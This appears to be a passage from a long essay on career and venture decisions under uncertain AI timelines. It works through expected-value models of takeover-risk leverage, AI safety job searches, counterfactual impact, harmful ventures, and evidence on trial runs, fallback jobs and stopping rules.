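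How much a given effort reduces the risk of an AI takeover depends on how high that risk already is. If the effort always improves the odds of avoiding a takeover by the same small percentage, it reduces a takeover risk of r by an amount proportional to r × (1 − r). This is 0.16 when the risk is 20% and 0.25 when it is 50%, so the same effort reduces the risk about 1.6 times as much at 50%. But at a risk of 95% it is less than 0.05. Someone who thinks a takeover is almost certain if transformative AI comes soon therefore has a reason to concentrate on scenarios where it comes later, because effort is more likely to change the outcome there.

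Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and finds that work aimed at longer timelines is less often useful if AI comes soon. A person can usually move from urgent work to slower work later, but can't go back and do the urgent work once its deadline has passed. This favors starting with the urgent work, except where slower work has to start early, as with building a research field or negotiating a treaty.

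Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general claim. It compares three dates by which AI research might become fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing a takeover is only worth as much as the future that follows, so the benefit of such work is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Arguments for focusing on short timelines tend to be based only on how much a person could reduce the risk. But if a future that begins in 2035 would be better than one that begins in 2027, the same reduction does more good in 2035.

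Two researchers at Forethought separately estimated the second factor by multiplying the chances of avoiding four ways the future could go badly even without an AI takeover. A group of fewer than 20 people could seize control of nearly everything. A pandemic or war could wreck civilization. The people in charge could have values that would never lead to a good future, or they could start with decent values but fail to think them through or to compromise with others.

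| Date of automated AI research | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. In 2027, the main danger is that sudden AI progress could let a few people take power before institutions react. By 2045, the main concern is that China or another authoritarian government is more likely to lead. The first researcher's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but the value for 2035 is still much higher.

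These numbers aren't very reliable. One researcher's estimate of how good the future is likely to be is four or five times the other's, and they describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest. Their more reliable point is that anyone comparing timelines has to estimate both factors.

### Researchers and funders

If the estimates are about right, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once meet this condition. A software engineer who would need a year of training probably doesn't, because the end of 2027 is a little over a year away.

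Donors, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year, because new organizations would have no time to grow and new researchers would have no time to learn. With more time, donors can invest the money and fund projects gradually. They may also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers, on a much larger scale than they could hire people. Forethought therefore advises donors to focus on timelines nearer to 2035.

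Growth also helps here. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their current size over eight years. But governments and other donors would also have eight more years to notice the problem, so each dollar might achieve less.

Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, while a funder could reduce it only half as much in 2027 as in 2035. After adjusting for the value of the future, L is 1.3 to 1.5 for the researcher and 0.33 to 0.38 for the funder. The two should then weight the scenarios very differently, even if their timelines are identical. The prize in the running example is money to donate, so the funder's figure applies, and it raises the break-even credence from 30% to more than 50%.

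For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better, the benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. That chance is probably higher on longer timelines, with more safety research and slower progress once AI research is automated. Forethought is unsure whether the possible improvement grows or shrinks with time and tentatively recommends focusing on dates around 2045. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against his position. He currently doubts that so much of the effort should go to such work, or that it has more leverage on longer timelines, but he is very uncertain about both.

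### A master's degree in public policy

Levin, a newsletter writer on a four-year break from a master's degree, gives an example of how much leverage can matter. Someone who wants to work on AI policy can take a job in January 2027 or spend two years on a degree first. The degree makes them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. After that, it makes no difference because the rest of their résumé matters more.

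If someone plans around a single median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, starting now and starting in 2029 have equal value. Starting now gives seven years of work, and starting in 2029 gives five years that are each worth 1.4 times as much, which is also equivalent to seven.

Using a distribution of dates, as Ord recommends, can put the degree slightly ahead, depending on how the dates are spread. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the student loses two years of work and never uses the degree. If it arrives after 2036, the degree produces 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 years' worth of work by then, compared with ten without it. The possible loss is 2 and the possible gain is 1.2, so the late date has to be at least 1.7 times as likely as the early one for the degree to break even. With 20% on the end of 2028, 40% on the end of 2033 and 40% on dates after 2036, the student can expect to produce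 7.28 years' worth of work with the degree and 7.20 without it.

Levin next replaces the arrival date with the dates of the decisions that shape how AI turns out. People have probably made some of them already, and will make others well after AI research becomes automated. The table starts with a rough split that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, then applies Levin's leverage multipliers. The last column compares the work a person would do in each period if they took the degree and if they didn't.

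| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after leverage | Work with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 |

Without leverage, the degree's total is

0.25 × 1.4 + 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.03,

compared with 1 for taking the job immediately. Many important decisions come after graduation, so the degree wins by 3%. With leverage, its total falls to

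0.24 × 1.4 + 0.19 × 1.4 + 0.13 × 1 = 0.73,

and the job is clearly better.

Nearly all the inputs are guesses. Levin assumes the 40% improvement, and adapted the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, noting that they may be totally wrong. But the multiplier of 3 could be much lower without changing the decision. The job is the better choice as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036. The multiplier for later years doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference then. If the multiplier for work before 2029 really is 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to break even.

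The calculation also assumes that students do no useful work and that work affects only decisions made in the same period. A student who did 60% as much policy work as a full-time employee would break even with a multiplier of 3. But a person who starts work in 2027 may help write a rule that still matters in 2031, or train a colleague whose work still matters then, which strengthens the case for the job.

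### Alice's search for work in AI safety

People who want to move into AI safety often face a less certain choice than enrolling in a degree, because nobody has offered them a position. Alice, the senior software engineer with six months of savings, is an example from Dan MacKinlay's 2025 model of such a move. Whether she should take unpaid time off to apply for jobs depends mainly on five numbers:

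- r, the number of jobs she can apply for in a year
- p, her chance of getting an offer from each application
- c, her burn rate, which is what a year of searching costs her in lost income and prospects
- S, how much better a year in the new job is than a year in the old one, counting both her pay and the good she does
- ρ, her discount rate, which is higher if she expects transformative AI sooner.

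MacKinlay suggests setting the discount rate to one divided by the number of years until AI makes the new job obsolete. With a three-year horizon, ρ is 1/3, and the job is worth S/ρ, or three years of its annual advantage. Offers arrive at a rate of r × p a year, so a year of searching brings an expected gain of r × p × S/ρ and costs c. Setting these equal gives the break-even chance per application:

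p* = cρ / (rS).

Alice's runway, or how long she can afford to search, doesn't appear in the formula. If every application has the same chance, each month of searching is the same bet as the month before. A longer runway increases the expected gain or loss from searching, but doesn't change whether it is a gain or a loss.

Alice's burn rate is $50,000 a year, so a full six months costs $25,000. The new job would cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations. Suppose that she values the good she would do there at $100,000 a year, so S is $22,000, and that she applies for 24 jobs a year with a three-year horizon. Then

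p* = 50,000 × (1/3) / (24 × 22,000) = 3.2%.

At that chance per application, she has about a 32% chance of an offer within six months, so the search can be worth trying even though it will probably fail. Its expected value is about $10,000 if each application has a 5% chance of success, and about −$7,500 if each has a 2% chance.

The threshold depends heavily on how much good she expects to do. If she values that good at $90,000 instead of $100,000, she needs a 5.8% chance per application. At $78,000 or less, no chance is high enough, because even getting the job would leave her no better off by her own standards.

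A shorter AI horizon also raises the threshold, from 0.9% with a ten-year horizon to 9.5% with a one-year horizon, because she would have little time to do good after being hired. Leverage can offset this. If a one-year horizon also tripled the good she did each year, to $300,000, the threshold would fall back to 0.9%. Short timelines will therefore seem to favor staying in the job if someone uses them only to discount future good, and leaving if they consider only leverage.

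Real acceptance rates are uncomfortably close to Alice's threshold. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts one AI safety program's rate at roughly 3.5% and says rates below 5% are very common. It argues that applying can still be worthwhile for people with free time or a poorly paid alternative. Alice has neither, though an experienced engineer may have a better chance than the average applicant. Rates may also be falling. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, by someone who spent most of 2025 applying, says the number of applicants is growing at "a preposterous rate". It recommends that people with short timelines, enough savings and the ability to motivate themselves stop applying and start doing useful work.

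Alice should also lower her estimate as rejections come in. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that employers want her kind of background, and that each application has a 10% chance of success if they do and no chance if they don't. Her average chance per application starts at 5%, well above the threshold. After eight rejections it is 3%, so she should stop after about four of her six months.

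### The person who would otherwise be hired

Alice's $100,000 is the value of all the work she would do in the job. If she turned it down, the employer would usually hire someone else. If that person would have done $80,000 worth of good a year, Alice's counterfactual impact (the good she adds beyond what would have happened without her) is only $20,000, far less than the $78,000 she gives up.

Alice can't observe the runner-up, but MacKinlay estimates the gap between them from how talent varies among applicants. The model assumes that employers always hire the best people and that Alice doesn't know where she ranks. If 300 people apply for 10 jobs, she has a 3.3% chance of being hired. If she is hired, her average impact depends on how rare exceptional people are.

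Suppose first that the amount of good applicants would do follows an exponential distribution, a light-tailed distribution in which exceptional people are very rare. Someone who beats a rival then does so by the same amount on average, however good the rival is, and that amount equals the average applicant's impact. With 300 applicants for 10 jobs, the average hire is 4.4 times as good as the average applicant. If the average hire does $100,000 of good a year, Alice's expected counterfactual impact is therefore about $23,000 a year. More applicants mean better hires but also better runners-up, so the average gap stays the same.

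Under a power law, a few people would do many times more good than average. The exponent, α, describes how quickly people become rarer as the good they would do increases. When α is 2, people who would do twice as much good are about four times as rare, and when α is 1.2, they are only about 2.3 times as rare. In a large pool of applicants, the expected counterfactual impact of someone who gets hired is roughly the average hire's impact divided by α.

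| Distribution of talent | Counterfactual impact per year if hired |
|---|---|
| Exponential | $23,000 |
| Power law, α = 2 | $50,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $67,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | $83,000 |

Only the last of these exceeds Alice's $78,000, and only by $5,000, so her threshold would be about 14% per application. When impact is heavy-tailed, being hired from a larger pool is more valuable because it is stronger evidence that she is one of the exceptional people. If α is 1.5, doubling the number of applicants raises the average hire's impact by about 60%, which brings her counterfactual impact to $106,000, but it also halves her chance of being hired. Nobody has measured α for AI safety, so applicants can't look up which row of the table applies to them.

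Alice already donates $18,000 a year from her current job, so with the exponential distribution, being hired would add only about $5,000 a year to the good she does. If she can afford to lose $25,000 on a search, she can afford to donate it, and the donation doesn't depend on getting an offer. MacKinlay recommends this to most people in her position unless they have strong evidence that talent is very heavy-tailed and that they are in the tail.

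MacKinlay also argues that too many people may apply. In one heavy-tailed version of the model, the field benefits most from about 11,600 applicants, but people keep entering until there are over 178,000. The explanation given is that Alice needs an expected gain of only $690 to justify another application, while the field loses $18,000 in donations when she searches. But the $690 is per application, while the $18,000 is per year. At 24 applications a year, the $690 adds up to about $16,700, which removes most of the difference. The model therefore doesn't give a good reason to think that the number of applicants is so far above the ideal.

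Employers are probably worse at finding the best candidates than the model assumes. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complains that staff who run hiring often lack expertise in the subject, which makes them cautious and inclined to favor people they already know. A strong outside applicant might then lose to a weaker one. But if she got the job, she might be replacing someone much worse than the second-best applicant, which would make her counterfactual impact larger.

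Starting an organization avoids direct competition for an existing job. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field steers people away from founding by giving researchers more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers. If so, no one else might have started the organization, and most of what a successful organization achieves could count as the founder's impact. The founder still has to subtract what its staff and donors would have done otherwise. Suppose an organization does $2 million of good a year, and its staff and donors would have done $1.5 million of good elsewhere. The founder's contribution is then $500,000 a year, minus the good they would have done in their old job.

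### Ventures that might do harm

A venture connected with AI could waste time and money, and it could also leave the world worse off, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. An expected-value calculation includes this harm like any other outcome, with a negative value.

In the short world of the running example, let the years' pay stand for units of good done for others. The venture still has a 10% chance of producing 40 units, but now has a 5% chance of doing harm worth H, and otherwise produces 1. Its advantage over the job is

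D(short) = 0.1 × 40 − 0.05H + 0.85 × 1 − 3 = 1.85 − 0.05H.

The venture is worse than the job if the harm exceeds 37 units, even though success is twice as likely as harm.

For someone who values good linearly, making a venture larger usually strengthens the case for leaving, but possible harm can reverse this. If both the prize and the harm grow by a factor of s, the advantage of leaving is s × (4 − 0.05H) − 2.15.

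| Harm, H | Original scale | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.85 | +37.85 | +397.85 |
| 60 | −1.15 | +7.85 | +97.85 |
| 100 | −3.15 | −12.15 | −102.15 |

When H is above 80, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, so a more ambitious version of the venture is worse. At a large scale, whether the venture does more good than harm on average matters so much that the salary and the cost of failure hardly affect the decision. Estimating whether the product is good for the world is therefore more important than estimating the size of its market, and a founder who does only the second has left out the more important estimate.

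A venture can also do harm by succeeding. Suppose a company's training method would make AI systems safer and more powerful. If it works, it has a 45% chance of doing 40 units of good and a 55% chance of doing 40 units of harm, for an average of −4. Talent, funding and hard work raise the chance of success, so they make the expected result worse. The founder might still become rich, because investors pay for a useful product and other people bear most of the harm. A calculation based on the founder's income would then favor leaving the job, even though the expected effect on others favors staying.

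People in AI safety disagree about whether joining a company that builds frontier AI does good for others. Supporters hope to make its systems safer from the inside, and critics argue that talented, well-meaning employees speed up the AI race. If someone equally capable would otherwise take the job, a new employee does little to speed up the race or improve safety. Almost any job will look beneficial to a person who counts all the good they do in it but only the harm that wouldn't have happened without them.

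Harmful ventures are also more likely to go ahead when many people consider them independently, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each launch the same project, which would do 1 unit of harm on average. Each estimates its value with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 units. Any one of them has a 31% chance of wrongly thinking the project is beneficial, but the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Someone who notices that several capable people have looked at the same idea and left it alone has good reason to ask them why before resigning to pursue it.

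## Trying the venture before leaving the job

Asking why other people haven't pursued an idea is an easy way to learn about a venture before resigning, and so is running a small trial. A would-be founder can build a rough version in the evenings and see whether anyone pays for it, and someone drawn to AI safety can try a small research project while still earning a salary. The comparison so far has mostly been between staying and leaving immediately, but most people can also stay for now, find out more, and leave only if the results are good.

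### What a trial is worth

Suppose that one venture in five is good and has a 50% chance of success, and that the rest are sure to fail. The overall chance of success is still 10%, as in the running example. Suppose also that a trial costs 0.3 years' pay and shows whether the venture is good.

In the long world, leaving for a good venture is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 years' pay, four more than the job. If the venture is bad, the person keeps the job and loses only the cost of the trial. The trial's advantage over simply staying is therefore

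0.2 × 4 − 0.3 = +0.5,

compared with −0.8 for quitting at once. The trial makes success no more likely. Its benefit is that four times out of five it saves the two years' pay that a failure would have cost. Economists call this benefit option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

In the short world, the delay may cost the person the prize. Let *a* be the share of short worlds in which the delayed venture still pays in time. The trial's advantage is then

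0.2 × (0.5a × 39 − 2) − 0.3 = 3.9a − 0.7.

The table gives each plan's advantage over keeping the job, in years' pay. Quitting at once gives +1.9 if a venture started today always pays off in time. For someone certain of a short world, the trial is therefore better only if *a* is above two thirds. Someone less certain can accept a longer delay, because they also count the trial's benefit in the long world.

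| Credence in a short world | Quit at once | Trial, a = 50% | Trial, a = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.26 | +0.65 | +0.85 |
| 50% | +0.55 | +0.88 | +1.36 |
| 80% | +1.36 | +1.10 | +1.88 |
| 100% | +1.90 | +1.25 | +2.23 |

At a credence of p, the trial beats quitting at once if *a* is above 1 − 1/(3p). The threshold is 33% at a credence of 50% and 58% at a credence of 80%. Below a credence of one third, the trial is the best of the three options no matter how much is lost by delaying.

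A trial can also change what a cautious person should do. Someone with logarithmic utility and two years' pay in savings should never quit immediately in the base case. But in the long world, the trial is better for them than keeping the job, and the same is true in the short world if *a* is above about 63%. With a risk aversion of 2, the trial barely breaks even in the long world and is slightly worse than keeping the job in the short one, so someone that cautious needs a cheaper test.

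### Trials under short timelines

If transformative AI comes soon, delaying the venture does more harm and leaves less time to use what the person learns from the trial. But a venture started today may also be too late. If quitting now and trying the venture first face the same deadline, trying first is better under short timelines as long as the delay reduces the venture's chance of paying off by less than a third.

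The earlier venture pays after one year of full-time work. With a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, it pays in time in 74% of short worlds if the founder quits at once, and in 62% if the founder runs a six-month trial first. Even so, the trial is worth more in the short world, at +1.74 compared with +0.89 for quitting at once. Quitting at once would become the better plan only if the trial took about 18 months or longer.

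At 99% credence in a short world, quitting immediately for this venture is worse than keeping the job, but trying it for six months first is worth 0.25 years' pay more than keeping the job. Even someone almost sure that AI is coming soon can have a good reason to run a quick test, because most of what they risk by quitting is the pay they would lose if the idea turned out to be bad.

Testing the venture sooner is still worth some lost pay. Each month of delay costs this founder nearly four weeks' pay in the short world, or about two weeks' pay at even odds. A month of unpaid leave costs a little over four weeks' pay. If it replaces four months of evening work, it saves three months of delay, worth about six weeks' pay at those odds, so taking the leave is better.

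### What a trial can reveal

Real trials sometimes give wrong answers. Suppose the result is right only 80% of the time, for good and bad ventures alike. An encouraging result then raises the chance that the venture is good from 20% to 50%, and the chance of success from 10% to 25%. The trial's advantage in the long world falls from +0.5 to almost nothing. At even odds, for the trial to beat quitting at once, *a* has to be above 65% instead of 33%.

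Some ventures are also hard to judge from outside, and a few weeks of evening work won't settle whether they will succeed. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) points out that even professional investors can't tell in advance which ideas will work, and that most venture capital investments return less than the investors put in.

A trial should test whatever is most likely to make the venture fail. AI tools have made it easy to build a working demonstration, so having one is now only weak evidence that a company will succeed. A stranger's willingness to pay is stronger evidence. For a move into AI safety, the equivalent might be whether an experienced researcher finds the person's first project useful enough to want a second.

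### Founders who keep their day job

Pierre Omidyar launched eBay while working for a software company, and did not intend to leave until he saw how well the market responded. Stories like this prove little, since few people hear about the side projects that failed. In *Should I Quit My Day Job?*, Raffiee and Feng (2014) looked for better evidence in a survey that has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 22. The survey records when each job began and ended, which shows who ran a business while working for someone else.

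The study covered 2,198 spells of full-time self-employment between 1994 and 2008, by 1,093 people. After allowing for differences in education, pay, family income, industry and experience, Raffiee and Feng found that people who had started part-time had a 33.3% lower hazard of exit than those who went straight into full-time self-employment, meaning that at any given point they were a third less likely to quit. If 40% of those who went straight in quit within five years, this reduction would imply that about 29% of those who started part-time did.

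Part of this difference comes from how the study counts failures. It includes only people who eventually went full-time and measures survival from that point, so someone who spent six months of evenings on a business and then dropped it isn't counted as a failure. In the running example, every bad venture would disappear from the data this way. The person making the choice still benefits, because the purpose of a trial is to drop bad ideas early.

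A more serious problem is that people with better ideas or judgment may be more likely to start part-time. If so, they would have lasted longer anyway, and copying them wouldn't help. Raffiee and Feng tested for such hidden traits and found no sign of them, but this kind of test can easily miss a real difference. Each extra year of part-time work was also associated with only a 2.5% lower hazard. Perhaps people learn what they need in the first few months, in which case a short trial would be enough, but the same pattern would appear if the part-time starters had been different from the beginning.

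The study also measures survival, not income. Its clearest practical finding may be that more risk-averse people were less likely to go straight into full-time self-employment, but no less likely to start a business on the side.

### The option to go back

People can also treat the venture itself as the trial, if they can return to a job should it go badly. Earlier research found that self-employed people earn less than similar employees and bear more risk. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that these estimates leave out the value of experimenting. People can quit a failing business after a year or two but keep running a successful one for decades, so comparing pay at a single moment is misleading.

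Manso followed 5,415 people from the same national survey between 1980 and 2012. Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?* reports that almost 52% of self-employment spells lasted less than two years. Those who failed and returned to salaried work earned almost as much as similar people who had never left it. Successful founders earned 10% more than similar employees. Over a lifetime, people who had ever been self-employed earned slightly more than those who hadn't.

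The people who tried self-employment chose to do so, and may have had advantages that the survey didn't record. The data also don't distinguish someone opening a corner store from someone trying to build the next Uber, as InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?* notes. The study is therefore better evidence about the fallback, which most of these people needed within a few years, than about the gains from a successful venture.

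Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, estimated the value of being able to return to paid work. They used data on almost 7,000 American men to model how people move between jobs and self-employment as they learn what they can earn. A quarter of those who became self-employed returned to paid work after one year, and 40% did so within five. In the model, an average 30-year-old who had to stay self-employed for the rest of his career would earn 6.6% less after tax than in paid work. If he could switch at any time, trying self-employment would raise his expected lifetime earnings by 0.8%.

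The option to return is therefore worth about 7% of lifetime earnings, and without it the average man should keep his job. The estimate leaves out the costs of starting a business, and most men in the model would need substantial extra pay to make up for disliking self-employment. The estimate also assumes decades of work in which to use the option. Someone who expects the old job to disappear in the short world should give more weight to the 6.6% loss in that world. The prize in the running example is far larger than what most self-employed people earn, so a founder with a real chance of winning it can't decide from these averages alone.

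### Leave with a right to return

A guaranteed job to go back to should make people more willing to try a venture. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, tested this with a change to Canadian maternity leave. Mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take a year off and return to their job. Those who gave birth a day earlier got about five and a half months less leave in the average province.

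The economists compared parents whose first child was born within 60 days of the cutoff. Parents can't control the exact date of a birth, so mothers on either side should otherwise be alike. Fathers, who rarely took the leave, served as a comparison group to remove the effects of anything else that changed at the new year. Five years later, the longer leave had raised the share of mothers who were self-employed by 1.9 percentage points, a large effect given that only 4.2% of the mothers in the sample were self-employed.

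Mothers with the longer leave were no more likely to change industry or move house, which suggests that the time off didn't simply make them want a new life. The effect was concentrated among women from industries where people who leave to start a business and later return take a larger pay cut. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research in which returning founders end up on a worse career path. The variation between industries may help to reconcile their study with Manso's, since the penalty could be small on average but large in some industries. If so, a person should find out how large it is in their own.

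The reform also extended partial pay from 25 weeks to 50, so the right to return may not have been enough by itself. New mothers may also respond differently from other workers. The study measures whether people started businesses, not whether they ended up better off than they would have been in their old jobs. But many of the new businesses had employees and earned above-median incomes, so these weren't just hobbies.

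Sweden requires employers to give workers up to six months' leave to start a business, and employees elsewhere can ask for similar leave. If the leave is unpaid, a six-month trial costs 0.5 years' pay instead of 0.3. In the running example, the trial still beats staying by 0.3 in the long world, and it beats quitting at once in the short world if *a* is above 72%.

### When the choice is close

Some people finish a trial and still can't decide. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, studied undecided people by setting up a website where they could let a coin toss settle a difficult decision. Users made 22,511 valid tosses, 2,186 of them about whether to quit a job. Two and six months later, Levitt asked users what they had done and how happy they were.

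On important decisions, about 56% followed the coin, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Heads therefore made a change about 12 percentage points more likely. Because chance alone decided who got heads, Levitt could estimate the effect of the change itself:

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

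After two months, the effect on happiness was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. After six months, making an important change had raised happiness by about one standard deviation, and the estimated effect of quitting a job was also large and statistically significant. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

The method magnifies errors as well as real effects. If the people who got heads were happier by 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, dividing by 0.12 would turn this into an effect of about 1.7 points. Participants completed only 8,159 of the six-month surveys, and those who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply. Most participants came from Levitt's Freakonomics audience, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. Six months is also too short to show what happened to their income. Those who quit in 2013 did so while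 job openings were rising.

The result is consistent with the evidence that founders expect too much, because the two concern different people. Those who resign for a venture are often those who most overestimated it, while those who toss a coin are still undecided. For someone who has corrected their estimates and finds the options nearly equal, the experiment is a modest reason to leave, but it doesn't justify ignoring a trial that went badly.

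### Runway

A founder's runway depends on spending as well as savings. Someone who has saved 1.2 years' pay and spends 60% of their pay has a runway of two years. If finding another job would take six months, that leaves only 18 months for the venture.

In MacKinlay's model of a job search, an offer can come in any month, but a venture usually needs a minimum amount of time before it can pay anything, so a runway shorter than that may be almost useless. If one attempt to get funding takes 1.5 years, as Tomasik guesses, it would use up the whole 18-month runway and leave no extra time if an investor was slow to decide.

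Founders who do raise money need savings mainly until the company has its first product, when their pay rises. But Ewens and colleagues also found that a founder-CEO is much more likely to be replaced once the company has a product, so the higher salary may not last long enough to rebuild all their savings.

A very long runway adds little in the short world. In the earlier example with a constant hazard rate and even odds, the venture had to pay within about 24 months to be worthwhile in that world, so savings for a fourth year would help mainly in the long world. The person might do better to spend some of that money on finishing sooner.

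### A stopping rule fixed in advance

A founder who has resigned without a trial can still limit the loss by deciding in advance when to give up. Suppose that 90% of good ventures and 10% of bad ones have a paying customer after a year. If nobody has paid by then, the chance that the venture is good falls from 20% to 2.7%, and its chance of success is 1.4%. The founder can then return to a job a year earlier than planned.

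| | D(short) | D(long) | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue for two years | +1.90 | −0.80 | 30% |
| Stop after one year without a customer | +2.25 | −0.18 | 7% |
| Same rule, but stop six months late | +1.88 | −0.55 | 23% |

The rule will end a few good ventures that were slow to find customers, but that is a much smaller loss than spending a second year on all the bad ones. Most of the rule's benefit disappears if the founder keeps going for another six months, which is easy to justify at the time.

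People may not follow through on a change they intend to make. Among Levitt's participants who had been certain they would make a change within two months, only about 80% had done so when the coin toss came up in favor of it, and fewer than half had when it came up against. Raffiee and Feng found that people who had started businesses before tended to give up sooner, and suggest that they may be quicker to close a struggling one. A founder without that experience could write down a result to reach by a set date and give it to someone who will ask about it.

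The rule should compare future costs with future gains and ignore what the founder has already spent. After one year, only one more year's pay is at stake, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2.6% in the short world or 8.3% in the long one. These thresholds are half those for leaving the job, so a founder may be right to continue at odds that wouldn't have justified resigning.

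### News about AI that should change the plan

If the trial shows that the venture is good, leaving is better than staying by 4 years' pay in the long world and, if the venture pays in time, by 17.5 years' pay in the short one. If the trial shows that the venture is bad, leaving loses 2 years' pay in both worlds. The decision doesn't depend much on the person's credence in a short world in either case, so they can ignore most new forecasts. The exception is news that transformative AI is so close that even a good venture would almost certainly be too late, which in the short world means that *a* is below about 10%.

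While the trial is running, a higher credence in a short world is mainly a reason to finish it faster. If the credence rises from 50% to 80%, the trial needs to leave enough time in 58% of short worlds instead of 33%. For example, if AI models reach the 80-hour time horizon by summer 2027, someone testing an idea at weekends might take unpaid leave to get an answer sooner.

News that employers have stopped hiring should make a person less willing to resign without a trial. If a failed founder couldn't find any work in the short world, quitting at once would be worth +1.0 there and the trial would be worth 4*a* − 0.9. The trial would then be the better choice if *a* was above 48%, down from 67%, because it lets the person keep the job if the venture turns out to be bad.

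The most important news may be about the product. If a new model lets customers make the same thing themselves in an afternoon, the results of an earlier trial are out of date, and the founder should ask the same customers whether they would still pay. A signed one-year contract is better evidence than a month of sales because it shows that a customer expects to need the product even as AI improves.
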